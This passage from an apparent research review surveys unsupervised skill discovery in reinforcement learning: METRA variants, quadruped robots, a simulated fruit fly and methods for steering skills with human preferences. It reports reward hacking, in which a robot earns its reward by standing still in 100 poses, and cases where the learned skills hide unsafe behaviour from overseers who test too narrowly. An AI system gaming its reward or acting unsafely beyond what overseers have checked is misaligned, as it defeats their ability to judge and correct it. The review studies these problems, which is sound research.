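| Replace Δ · z with a general network or a measure of the distance between s and s′ | Catastrophic loss of performance |
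| Set the weight on the penalty to 1 or less when learning the map | Worse coverage than with a weight of 2, 5 or 10 |

These results support part of each side's case. A contrastive bound can replace the Wasserstein distance when learning the map, so the distance is not needed to explain METRA. But the policy failed when it maximised the bound alone. The choice of Δ · z also matters a great deal, although mutual information alone gives no reason to prefer it. That choice keeps METRA's idea that a skill is a direction to travel in. The successful methods therefore combine recognisable codes with a preference for movement, whatever the objective is called.

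### What a code means somewhere else

Good coverage does not guarantee that a code will always produce the same behavior. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, trained METRA from a fixed starting point and found that the same code sent the agent along a different path when they moved the start. The policy had received the agent's absolute position as an input, and had learned what to do at particular places instead of a way of moving that works anywhere.

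To measure the effect, they trained a second policy to reach goals by choosing among the learned codes. The table gives this policy's success rate, averaged over four runs. GenDa is their own method.

| Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Four-legged robot, fixed start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
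| Four-legged robot, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

METRA did better than CSF from a fixed start here, although CSF's results for the humanoid varied widely between runs. Both methods almost always failed from a random start. Someone who tested every code from one starting point would have been misled about what the codes do.

GenDa makes two changes to METRA. First, it relabels stored episodes, because their labels go out of date as the map changes. For example, an episode collected under a code for north may look like a journey east on the current map. The new label is the direction from the episode's first state to its last on that map, and a further term stops all the labels from bunching together. Second, GenDa hides from the policy the information that the map already contains, which is mostly about where the agent is, and leaves it with information about the agent's body.

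The four-legged robot did not learn useful skills efficiently without relabelling. Without the hidden information, it still covered a lot of ground during training but did poorly from random starts, so measuring only coverage would not have revealed the problem.

### Structure from symmetry and from games

Chang and colleagues add the body's symmetry to METRA. The simulated ant looks the same after a quarter turn, and so does an open plain. The researchers prove that in such an environment, at least one of the best solutions has the same symmetry, so a program can search only symmetrical solutions without ruling out the best result. If code z makes the ant walk north, rotating the code by a quarter turn makes the ant walk east.

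METRA often learned clusters of nearly identical skills, while the symmetrical version spread its skills more evenly and covered more ground with both the ant and a four-legged robot. The conditions suited the symmetrical version, partly because Chang and colleagues recoloured the robot's floor to look the same in a mirror. Still, symmetry would make skills easier to predict, since a person who had seen one of the ant's skills could work out three others.

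A stronger claim comes from *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*. In this view, the rules of a game determine which behaviours emerge, and mutual information mainly attaches them to separate codes. The method trains two policies together. One sees the whole game and chooses a code every ten steps, with winning as its only reward. The other controls the body and receives

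r = r_game + λ ln q(z | s),

where λ sets the weight of the discriminator's reward. The discriminator and the policy that controls the body receive information only about the agent's own body. A code therefore cannot get its meaning from the opponent's position, for much the same reason that GenDa hides the agent's location.

The games include sumo wrestling between ants, air hockey between robot arms and boxing between humanoids. Each agent has only five or six codes. After training, a person can choose the codes with a keyboard, and people used them to steer an agent through a maze and make it push a cube without further training. In sumo, four people each played five matches against the trained agent and won two of the 20.

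This is some evidence that a few codes can organise complex behaviour well enough for people to use it. The sumo result shows that the agent plays well, but not how much of its skill comes from the game and how much from mutual information. CSF also needed more than mutual information, but its preference for travel was much less specific than the rules of boxing. An agent that learns by boxing gains useful skills partly because a person chose boxing, and some of those skills will be ways of hitting an opponent.

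### From closed simulations to open environments

By changing one thing in a simulation and repeating the training, researchers found that a bonus, a different starting point or a single term in the reward can change what an agent learns. These comparisons can also disprove reassuring assumptions about an agent. In the four-room grid, the agent explored all four rooms only when it had a bonus. Without the bonus, its discriminator was poorly trained outside the first room, and an overseer might have wrongly concluded that the agent preferred that room.

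The usual measurements capture little about the side effects of a skill. Coverage normally counts the places an agent's body reaches, so a robot that breaks a door to enter a room gets the same score as one that opens it. In the kitchen task, coverage counts only how many tasks from a fixed list the agent completes, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. The simulation also resets after each episode, usually within 50 to 1,000 steps, which repairs any damage. In a real building, the results of an agent's earlier behaviour would remain and affect both the agent and the people there.

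These tests also leave out much of what open environments contain. Zheng and colleagues tried METRA and CSF in a game where the agent has to find its way between five rooms while seeing only part of their changing layout. Neither method worked reliably. Zheng and colleagues also do not know whether CSF would work in worlds with many more objects, such as Craftax. Park and colleagues note that rewarding distance encourages large movements, which interferes with handling objects precisely.

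Most of these agents have a fixed number of codes, or a fixed space of directions, and train for a set time in one environment. DISCO-DANCE can add codes, but only within an environment a designer has already built. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about open-ended learning, in which an agent would keep acquiring goals as its surroundings changed. An overseer also cannot use them to predict which goals such an agent would acquire after testing.

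## Evidence from physical robots and from fruit flies

When a real robot falls, it can damage a motor, and somebody has to pick it up. Researchers who move skills learned from self-generated rewards onto physical robots therefore add rules that many of the simulation studies left out.

### Three discriminators on one robot

*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* describes a policy with 100 skill codes for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. For comparison, the developers also trained a version with a single DIAYN discriminator, which received the robot's velocity, rotation, tilt, joint angles and joint speeds. The reward rose faster than in any other version, but under most codes the robot just stood still, in a different pose for each. The developers call this reward hacking, although 100 distinct poses are a valid solution to the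 discriminator's formula.

Their remedy is to divide the measurements among three discriminators. One receives the robot's velocity and rotation, another its tilt, and the last its joint angles and speeds. The reward uses the average of their scores:

r = (1/3) Σ ln qᵢ(z | oᵢ) − ln p(z),

where oᵢ is the part of the observation that discriminator i receives. The maximum is ln 100, or 4.61. Suppose the robot stands level and still under every code, with its joints arranged differently each time. A single discriminator with all the measurements could recognise every code, and the robot would earn 4.61. With three discriminators, only the one for the joints can recognise the code while the other two have to guess, so the reward falls to 1.54. To earn the rest, the robot must also tilt and move differently under each code.

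The developers ran every skill for 20 seconds in simulation. They divided the range of each velocity, rotation and tilt measurement into 50 intervals and calculated the average share of intervals that the skills reached.

| What the discriminators receive | State coverage |
|---|---|
| One discriminator: velocity and rotation | 42.9% |
| One discriminator: velocity, rotation and tilt | 49.6% |
| One discriminator: all measurements | 22.2% |
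| Three discriminators: one part each | 58.7% |

The paper describes this as an 18.3% improvement over the best single discriminator, a difference of about nine percentage points. The measure understates the diversity of the version with all the measurements because it leaves out the joints, where that version found most of its variety. Few people would want that variety, though, because it amounts to 100 ways of standing still.

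The developers trained the policy entirely in simulation, varying friction, masses and motor strength and adding random pushes to prepare it for differences between the simulation and the real robot. They then ran it on a real A1 and describe the results as reliable, but they do not report the number of trials or falls. The test therefore shows that some skills transferred, but not how often they worked.

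The reward penalised joint acceleration, abrupt changes of command and collisions, as well as body motion and torque. Under the paper's formula, moving up or down at 1 metre per second subtracts 2 from the reward at each step, while the discriminators can add at most 4.61. A hopping skill is therefore at a disadvantage, however easily the discriminators recognise it. The developers did not train a version without the penalties, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the robot's steady walking comes from the discriminators.

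### Training on the robot itself

Sharma and colleagues used DADS, which rewards varied but predictable movement, to train a physical robot directly. The robot, a small four-legged D'Kitty with 12 motors, trained for about 20 hours over three days, including maintenance. It learned to stay upright in the first hour and developed a regular gait after five or six. After about 16 hours, it could walk reliably in different directions depending on the code it was given. In 20 trials with random codes, it travelled an average of 2.17 metres in 10 seconds and fell once. A planner could also combine the skills to move the robot to a chosen place without further training.

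Sharma and colleagues describe this as learning without rewards or demonstrations, but they restricted the robot in other ways. The model that predicted the robot's movement received only the robot's position on the floor, which favoured walking over other skills. They limited the motors to about half power because random exploration at higher power sometimes destroyed the motors. They also ended an episode when the robot tilted more than 25 degrees. As with the simulated hopper, this rule encouraged balance even though the reward had no term for it.

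Other influences were accidental. The three cables connecting the robot to its power supply and computer pulled on it as it moved. Sharma and colleagues think this encouraged it to learn several gaits, and to learn simpler movements than in simulation. They began with two robots in a walled area 4 metres square, but removed one because collisions were becoming more likely. As the remaining robot improved, it ran out of space, so they cut episodes from 200 steps to 60, which eventually harmed training. People also had to help the robot up and tighten its screws.

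Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a real A1 with five hours of data. Their method, URSA, learns to summarise the robot's posture in two numbers, and each skill is a target for the average of those numbers over time. URSA also uses a reward for moving forward and a set of safe states, defined by hand, in which the robot is upright. The policy must satisfy

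C(s, z) ≤ 0,

where C is the expected future cost of using skill z from state s, and only unsafe states have a positive cost. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but in principle it cannot outweigh a constraint. In practice, the program has to learn an estimate of C, so the robot can still fall when the estimate is wrong.

This variety helped when the researchers disabled some of the robot's joints or legs, because the program could try different skills to find one that still worked. URSA beat both comparison methods in three of five such tests on the real robot, although each test had only two runs.

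### Restrictions before deployment

*Divide, Discover, Deploy* directly measures the effect of a safety term. The researchers used ANYmal-D, a larger four-legged robot. They note that an intrinsic reward does not indicate whether a behaviour is safe for the hardware. They penalised high torques and joint speeds in every skill, and added a separate "style" reward for standing stably without touching anything with the trunk or upper legs. In simulation, they compared five training runs with the style reward and five without it.

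| Body part | Unwanted contacts without style reward (% per step) | Unwanted contacts with style reward (% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Thighs | 4.04 | 0.03 |
| Shanks | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Trunk | 0.46 | 0.00 |

The robot followed its codes more closely with a reward for standing still, although such a reward might be expected to make the skills harder to distinguish. The score, out of a maximum of 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.68 for position and from 0.56 to 0.72 for turning. The developers then sent codes to a real ANYmal-D by hand, and it could walk while pitching and turn while crouching.

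The safety terms did not prevent every kind of harmful behaviour. When the developers added a 10-kilogram box to the simulation and rewarded skills that moved it, the robot often pushed the box by ramming it. In another simulation, it explored a space full of obstacles but did not learn to avoid them.

Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, use diversity only to help the robot learn a task. Their reward is

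r = r_task + λ r_diversity,

and the program adjusts λ to improve the task reward alone. The researchers also choose which measurements the diversity reward uses, such as body height for crawling. The diversity reward by itself produced no useful skills on their obstacle courses. With both rewards, a real A1 leapt over a 46-centimetre gap, climbed a 25-centimetre platform and crawled under a 27-centimetre barrier.

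As training continued, the codes lost much of their separate meaning. On the leaping task, 43% of codes succeeded early in training and 97% at the end. Rho and colleagues welcome this because nobody has to search for a code that works, but it also leaves a person with less choice among behaviours.

None of these teams ran the self-generated reward on a robot without restrictions, so nobody knows how much damage it would have done. Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, had reference motions to guide their robot and still added reward terms to keep its movements stable. The designers could not list the skills in advance, but they could foresee some likely failures, such as falls and violent motor commands, and discourage them. This works best for dangers that a designer thinks of and the robot can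 measure.

### Twenty intrinsic rewards in a simulated fly

Animals also act without a task from a person, so researchers can compare their behaviour with that of self-rewarded agents. Brezovec and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity in fruit flies walking on a floating ball in the dark. Activity in one brain region, the inferior posterior slope, weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) tested which intrinsic rewards would produce similar behaviour and internal signals in an artificial agent.

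Researchers trained 20 agents in the same simulated fly body, each with a different intrinsic reward. Every tenth of a second, an agent chose one of seven actions: walk forward, turn left, turn right, turn hard left, turn hard right, stop, or groom. Fixed controllers based on recordings of real flies converted these choices into leg movements. Each agent made 50 million choices in arenas with obstacles and smells.

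The researchers then stopped the training and placed each simulated fly on a virtual ball, without sight or smell. Each agent did nine 30-minute runs, to match the recordings of nine real flies. The DIAYN agent had 50 skill codes and kept one code throughout each run.

In the main test, a statistical classifier predicted the direction of each turn from internal activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier. A second classifier used only the fly's or agent's speed and turning rate in the same period. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers also measured turning bias, ln(right turns / left turns), which is positive for a fly that mostly turns right.

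| Fly or agent | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from earlier movement | Turning bias (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 0.17 ± 1.90 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | −0.37 ± 2.27 |
| Never Give Up, a novelty reward | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.38 ± 1.46, from six runs |
| DIAYN before training | 53.9% | 52.3% | −0.05 ± 0.34 |

Never Give Up came closer to the flies' 66.5%, but Kutscher and colleagues favour DIAYN because it matched the flies on more measures at once. In both the flies and the DIAYN agent, predictions from internal activity were about 1.10 times as accurate as predictions from earlier movement. In Never Give Up, they were slightly less accurate than predictions from movement. DIAYN also reproduced the flies' wide range of turning habits. Nine of the 20 agents did not turn in both directions.

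The researchers also compared how internal activity relates to movement in the flies and in the agent. In the flies, the difference in activity between the left and right halves of the brain region had a correlation of 0.19 with turning speed, and the sum had a correlation of 0.43 with forward speed. The agent's network has no left and right halves, so the researchers searched its ten main patterns of activity for the pair whose difference and sum correlated best with turning and forward speed, respectively. The correlations were 0.15 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 and 0.11 before training.

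### What the match with flies can support

The match has clear limits. The DIAYN agent turned about 6 times a minute, while the flies turned about 14 times. Kutscher and colleagues also trained each agent only once, so the rewards might rank differently in another set of runs.

It is also unclear what the classifier detected. The DIAYN network receives the skill code as an input. If the agent turns right nine times in ten under one code and left nine times in ten under another, anyone who knows the code can predict its turns with 90% accuracy, however far ahead, even if the agent planned none of them. Kutscher and colleagues pooled the turns from all nine runs, so their classifier could have used such differences. They suggest that the signal reflects a lasting strategy rather than the next movement. A plan for a turn at least 8 seconds away also seems unlikely because training episodes lasted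 only 5 seconds.

Individual flies also had lasting turning habits. One turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. Always guessing each fly's more common direction would score about 61% on the researchers' measure, so part of the flies' 66.5% could come from differences between individuals. Brezovec and colleagues attribute some of these differences to slight asymmetries in how they mounted the flies, so DIAYN may partly match an effect of the experimental setup.

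The study supports DIAYN as a model of self-started action. An agent rewarded for recognisable behaviour can develop lasting habits, and internal activity that predicts its later turns, without a person giving it a task. The study does not show that flies maximise the same quantity, because a different process could produce similar habits. The best reward also depends on the purpose. In the comparison by Keller and colleagues, the best rewards for new visual tasks combined novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime, as Never Give Up does.

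The match also doesn't show that the agent has goals as an animal does. Kutscher and colleagues interpret each skill code as one fly and the full set of codes as a population. They suggest that evolution may favour different habits in different individuals so that the population explores more widely. Under a single code, the agent mainly has a tendency to move in a certain way. Researchers could test whether it pursues an outcome by blocking its usual route and seeing whether it looks for another, but the ball test had no destination.

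The results also give a rough idea of how much an observer gains from seeing the agent's internal activity. An observer could predict the DIAYN agent's turns with 74.7% accuracy from its earlier movement, 79.1% from the raw signals from its body, and 82.1% from the network's internal activity. The observer could therefore get most of this accuracy without looking inside the network.

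## Experiments in steering skill discovery towards human preferences

A penalty for falling rules out some bad skills, but it gives the agent no information about which of the remaining skills people want. Researchers have tried to supply that information through videos, recorded motions, games, spoken requests and choices between clips. Most of the tests are in simulation, and in many of them a program replaces the person.

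### Choosing between pairs of behaviours

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, add a reward learned from people's choices to a reward for diversity:

r = α r_human + r_diversity.

The diversity reward comes from LSD, which rewards the agent for moving far in the direction of its code. The weight α sets how much the preferences count.

To learn r_human, the program shows a person two short clips of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. A neural network gives each step a score, and the program assumes that the person prefers clip 1 with probability

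P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)],

where R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips. If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the person's actual choices as likely as possible. The person never has to explain a choice or write a formula for it.

The main test used a circular room with four hazardous areas. The agent could sense its position but not the hazards. A program made the choices in place of a person, favouring paths that went far from the centre and avoided the hazards. After training, a second policy with no information about the hazards had to reach random goals by choosing among the skills. The table gives averages over 1,000 goals.

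| Method | Goals reached | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Human-Aligned Skill Discovery | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

The preferences reduced the cost by 44%, and the agent reached almost as many goals as without them. SMERL, which satisfies the preferences first and adds variety afterwards, had the lowest cost but missed nearly a third of the goals.

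Because the formula adds the two rewards, enough diversity can make up for an unwanted act. Suppose a path through a hazard earns 2 more in diversity than a detour, but 3 less in r_human. With α = 0.5 the agent gains 0.5 by crossing the hazard, and with α = 1 it loses 1. The right α is hard to know in advance, so Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a policy that takes α as an input and lets the user choose it after training. With α = 0 the skills resembled LSD's, and as α increased they became safer but covered less of the room. However, anyone who can set α to zero can still use the unsafe skills.

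The benefit also depends on the amount of feedback, which the main experiments did not limit. With only 40 comparisons, the skills satisfied the preferences about as well as those learned by LSD, which used no comparisons. In a test with human choices, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons in an hour. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to answer the program's queries during skill learning. The results were similar to those with simulated preferences, but noisier. The researchers knew the task well, so the test is weak evidence of how other users would do.

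Preferences also can't make up for a diversity reward that fails. LSD did not learn useful skills with a simulated car, a four-legged robot or an ant, and in those tests the combined method relied mostly on the preferences.

The same group's earlier method, controlled diversity with preferences, used people's choices only to find desirable regions, then learned skills that ended there. In the circular room, its agent sometimes took an undesirable path to a safe goal. Hussonnois and colleagues illustrate the problem with a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. To address this, their newer method scores the whole path.

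When many people make the choices, they may want different things but agree about what is unsafe. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns skills from such a crowd's choices and tries to preserve the criteria its members share.

### Naming behaviours instead of comparing them

Pairwise choices work less well when people want several kinds of behaviour. Someone who wants a robot to both run and jump can't express that by choosing between a run and a jump. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask people to name the behaviour in each clip or mark it as irrelevant. They show that with n kinds of behaviour, the chance of learning about a wanted one from a single comparison falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the chance from a single label does not depend on n. They tested this in a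 circular room with 2 to 16 target sectors and found that, with four or more, skills trained on comparisons covered the targets much less reliably than skills trained on labels.

The method reserves an equal share of the skill codes for each named behaviour. It then adds the reward

r_relevance = ln q(c | s, a),

where c is the behaviour assigned to the current code and q is the probability that a classifier trained on the labels gives it. This resembles DIAYN's reward, but with names from people in place of arbitrary numbers. The agent loses reward if it jumps under a code reserved for running, so a person knows which codes should make it run.

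The main experiments used 1,400 simulated labels, but with only 40 the method still beat an unguided one. It helped that the program used the classifier to find promising clips, which raised the share of labels that marked a wanted behaviour above 50% for every body. When the program picked clips at random, that share was only 2% for the hopper and 15% for a four-legged robot. Choosing promising clips makes better use of people's time, but it also shows them fewer of the other clips, where an unexpected danger may be more likely to appear.

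The researchers also labelled 400 clips themselves in about 20 minutes, or about three seconds per clip, which is similar to the time per comparison in their earlier study. The resulting skills looked much like those learned from simulated labels, although the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time. Hussonnois and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to differences between human judgement and the formula behind the simulated labels. Such differences may also affect other results from simulated feedback.

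### Constraints set in advance

A designer who already knows what is dangerous can write a constraint before training. Safety-aware skill discovery takes constraints from the user, trains a critic to estimate whether a skill will violate them, and discourages skills that the critic rates as unsafe. The robot trained by Grillotti and colleagues learned under a similar constraint against falling.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) criticizes safety-aware skill discovery because the agent may violate the constraint while the critic is still learning what leads to a violation. Its own method first trains a safety policy, then uses that policy's critic during exploration to decide when the safety policy should take over.

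Someone still has to provide examples of unsafe behaviour. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, generate them with a skill-learning method based on DIAYN. Some skills reach the goal and others break the rules, and their codes make them easy to sort. The program uses both kinds to learn a *safe set*, which limits where the agent may explore later. Unwanted skills are therefore useful as examples of what to avoid, provided the agent can practise them where they do no harm.

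A learned constraint can also be too strict. In one navigation task, an agent with fewer than 125 demonstrations failed to learn because the safe set shrank after failed attempts until the agent hardly left its starting point. Quessy and colleagues got the agent to learn from 25 demonstrations by deleting recent episodes from its memory when it was doing badly. The demonstrations in this test came from hand-written controllers, so the improvement was not due to skill learning.

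### Videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour

It can be easier to show a behaviour than to write a rule for it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, usually use four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from pairs of successive states. Their method, DoDont, then multiplies METRA's reward by the classifier's output:

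r = p(s, s′) (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Here p is close to 1 for a movement like those in the wanted videos and close to 0 for one like those in the unwanted videos. A step that earns 1 under METRA might earn 0.9 if it resembles the wanted videos and 0.05 if it resembles the unwanted ones. Adding p to the reward instead of multiplying by it worked less well in every version Kim and colleagues tried.

With METRA alone, a simulated four-legged robot mostly learned to roll. When the researchers added videos of running as the wanted behaviour and videos of random movement as the unwanted behaviour, it learned to run upright in all directions, although the videos showed only some of them. Even one video of each kind was enough. The robot took much longer to learn when the researchers rewarded the wanted behaviour without also discouraging the unwanted behaviour.

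Kim and colleagues also compared videos with hand-written rewards. For the half-cheetah, a reward for running minus a penalty for flipping worked badly, because ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty. Videos of running and flipping worked better. But when the agent only had to stay out of the left side of an area, a simple written reward worked better than videos. Videos therefore seem most useful for behaviour that is hard to define.

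Multiplication also has a weakness. An unwanted step earns almost nothing but is not penalised, so an agent might still cross a narrow hazard if it can earn enough on the other side. The classifier was also trained on only two groups of behaviour. If the robot does something that appears in neither, such as pulling down a shelf, p will not necessarily be low. The videos must also come from the robot's own environment, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such videos are often unavailable.

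### Spreading a few labels across a map

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, collect labels during training and do without a classifier. A labeller marks short clips, usually 20 steps long, as good, neutral or bad. The program then uses a map like METRA's, on which states a few steps apart lie close together, and assumes that neighbouring states are about equally desirable. Each state receives the weight

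w(s) = [exp(−d_neutral) + 2 exp(−d_good)] / [exp(−d_bad) + exp(−d_neutral) + exp(−d_good)],

where each d is the distance on the map to the nearest state with that label. The weight lies between 0 and 2 and multiplies the reward for travel. If the nearest bad state is 0.5 away, the nearest neutral state 2 and the nearest good state 4, the weight is 0.23.

Luan and colleagues tested the method with 40 labels from a program. Their measure adds one point for every safe square that the skills visit and subtracts one for every unsafe square. In the table, DoDont uses labels collected during training instead of videos. The last column shows COLLIE with weights written by hand.

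| Task for the simulated ant | METRA | DoDont | COLLIE | Hand-written weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head north | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Stay within a range | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Avoid a hazardous area | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |

Guidance made a large difference on the first two tasks, where METRA mostly explored unsafe squares. It made no clear difference on the third, where METRA already scored well. COLLIE's score for heading north fell to 1,036 with 20 labels and 801 with 10, and these scores varied widely between runs.

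Some skills were unsafe despite good coverage. In another test, which penalized entering hazardous areas, COLLIE's best skill on the range task scored 674, but its average skill scored −913. A person who picked a code at random could still send the ant well into a hazardous area.

The assumption about neighbouring states is weakest where safety changes suddenly, such as at the edge of a staircase, where one more step can make a robot fall. When Luan and colleagues made labels unreliable in a narrow band around the safety boundaries, the score for heading north dropped from 1,333 to 1,084.

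COLLIE has people label the clips that differ most from those already labelled. This gives them a better chance of seeing something unexpected than a search for behaviours they have already named.

### Recorded motions

A humanoid can move in so many ways that it may never produce a clip that a person would approve. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 recorded motions, including walking, running, sidestepping and punching, to guide a simulated humanoid with 69 controls. Before the humanoid starts to practise, a neural network assigns each motion its own direction on a sphere, and these directions become skill codes. The humanoid then earns a DIAYN-type reward for reaching states that the network associates with its code. Other directions are available for new skills.

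Each recorded motion gives its code a meaning in advance, but the humanoid can still learn variations. The recordings included only one sidestep, to the right, yet the humanoid learned to sidestep in several directions and to punch at new targets. A user can choose codes close to a recorded motion's code for a faithful copy, or codes farther away for more variety.

Rho and colleagues compared the method with Meta-Motivo, which learns by imitation. Their humanoid followed the recorded positions more closely for four of the five kinds of motion, while Meta-Motivo's moved more naturally for four of the five. In another test, the humanoid had to reach a goal while moving backwards. It took a long detour to avoid turning round, whereas CALM, another imitation method, eventually ran forwards.

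METRA's reward was a poor fit for these motions. After a full walking cycle, the body returns to nearly the same pose. If the state includes only the pose, the cycle starts and ends at nearly the same place on the map, so the total reward is close to zero. Rewarding travel helped agents explore mazes, but it doesn't help with repeated movements.

### Games

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* argues that a good set of recordings can take a lot of work to prepare, while the rules of a game take only a few lines of code. The researchers had a Gemini model describe a video of each skill and measured variety by how much the descriptions differed. On this measure, the game-guided skills were about twice as diverse as those of the best unguided method for the ant and the humanoid, and 28% more diverse for the robot arm.

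Five people, including two of the paper's authors, then used the skills in two mazes and a cube-pushing task. After at most five minutes of practice, they succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task. But the agent learns only what its game requires. For example, the developers do not expect a humanoid trained in boxing to learn to handle small objects.

Testing each code separately would not reveal everything these agents can do. In air hockey, each skill moves the robot arm to one part of the table and holds it there. The arm strikes the puck only when the player switches between skills. In boxing, one skill can put the humanoid in a backward lean, and switching to another skill from that position produces a much stronger punch than usual. An overseer would therefore have to test sequences of codes. Six codes give 30 ordered pairs of different codes and 150 sequences of three in which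 the code changes each time.

### Robots with a stated purpose

A robot in open-ended learning can spend a long time on things its user does not care about. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025), the user states a general purpose aloud, such as "Learn to manipulate blue objects". A program detects the objects in the scene, and a language model selects those that fit the purpose. The robot starts near one of them and receives three equally weighted rewards: one for novelty, one for bringing its gripper within 15 centimetres of a selected object, and one for lifting it at least 5 centimetres.

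The method, called Purpose-Directed Open-Ended Learning, was tested on a simulated arm with three coloured cubes and two boxes. The 24 test goals included body postures, reaching, pushing, and placing a cube in a box. With three training runs for each purpose, the method did better than two unfocused methods on goals involving the chosen cube. The robot learned to put that cube in a box, which it barely began to learn with the other methods. It did somewhat worse with the other cube.

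The user's sentence determines which object the robot attends to, but engineers decided in advance that attending to an object means approaching and lifting it. The robot can still learn other skills, as it did with pushing. However, none of the three rewards discourages harm, so a robot meant to practise with cups could earn the full reward for lifting a cup and then drop it.

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, give language a larger role. One language model asks the user questions until the user confirms that it has understood the purpose. A second divides the purpose into *missions*, the results the robot should bring about. A third writes a *drive* for each mission, a formula whose value falls to zero when the mission is complete. The robot finds its own goals and skills for reducing these drives.

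For example, one purpose was to sort apples by colour, with the red apple on the right side of the table. The drive for placing it was

drive = max(0, 0.5 − x),

where x is the apple's horizontal position. At x = 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and anywhere beyond the middle of the table it is zero. A person can read this formula and look for mistakes. It says nothing about height, for instance, so it could also be zero if the apple had fallen off the right side.

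Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 45 vague requests for three tasks, to imitate users without expertise. When the system also had a picture of the intended result, it needed an average of 3 rounds of questions. With text alone it averaged 4.5 rounds and sometimes needed as many as 11. An expert then checked the drives and found that, for the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, they were invalid in 6 of 15 cases, mostly because the description was still ambiguous. When the researchers ran an ambiguous description several times, the system often produced different drives. They suggest that the system ask the user more questions when this happens.

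In a test of the complete system, a robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum. Drives from a dialogue can therefore direct a robot efficiently when they are correct, but the test did not cover incorrect drives.

### Human effort, diversity and unforeseen dangers

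The amounts of human input in the table come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the effort involved.

| Guidance | Human input in the tests | When it enters | Cost to diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 1,400 human choices in an hour; otherwise simulated | During training | Less coverage as α rises |
| Named behaviours | 400 human labels in 20 minutes; otherwise simulated | During training | Fewer behaviours that people call irrelevant |
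| Good, neutral and bad labels | 40 simulated labels, or 100 for images | During training | Less exploration of areas labelled bad |
| Safety constraints | A written rule, or examples of violations | Before training | Loss of skills that break the rule |
| Videos | Usually eight | Before training | Fewer skills that resemble the unwanted videos |
| Recorded motions | 20 | Before training | Skills stay close to the recordings |
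| Games | Rules and a reward | Before training | Only what the game requires |
| Stated purpose | One sentence, or several rounds of dialogue | Before training | Worse results on unrelated tasks |

Some of this effort is easy to overlook. A safety constraint may take only one line to write, but someone must first know the danger and find a way to measure it. The spoken purpose is short because the engineers had already chosen the rewards for approaching and lifting.

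Guidance given before training can influence the robot from the start, but Hussonnois and colleagues argue that it can't adapt to unforeseen situations, and that people should therefore give feedback during training. A person watching a robot might notice that it has learned to climb a bookcase, even if nobody had thought to forbid it, but the feedback comes after the robot has tried the behaviour. Hussonnois and colleagues' methods also begin with unguided exploration, because early clips give people little to judge. COLLIE likewise introduces its weights gradually. On a physical robot, damage could occur before the feedback had any effect.

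Combining constraints with human feedback would make sense, because a constraint could prevent known dangers from the first step while people watched for others. People would still see only a small part of what the agent does. COLLIE's labeller, for example, judges 800 states (40 clips of 20 steps), and a rare danger could easily be missing from them.

The experiments also provide little evidence that people would catch an unforeseen danger even if a clip contained one. A simulated judge applies a formula that the researchers wrote before training, so it can detect only dangers they had foreseen. When the researchers labelled behaviours themselves, they saw each clip as a still image of the agent's path, which showed where the agent went but would not have shown a vase it knocked over. To test this directly, researchers could add a hazard to the environment without telling the judges, then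 measure how often the judges noticed it and whether the agent learned to avoid it.

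## Language models that set their own tasks

A language model can write down its task, which should make it easier to oversee than a simulated ant, whose activity a person has to infer from its path. How much this helps depends on where the task came from. In some experiments, a person asks the question and a skill code only changes how the model answers. In others, the model writes practice problems and trains on them. Researchers have also left trained models alone in a simulated world or a folder of files, with no further training, to see what they would do.

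### A skill code for answers

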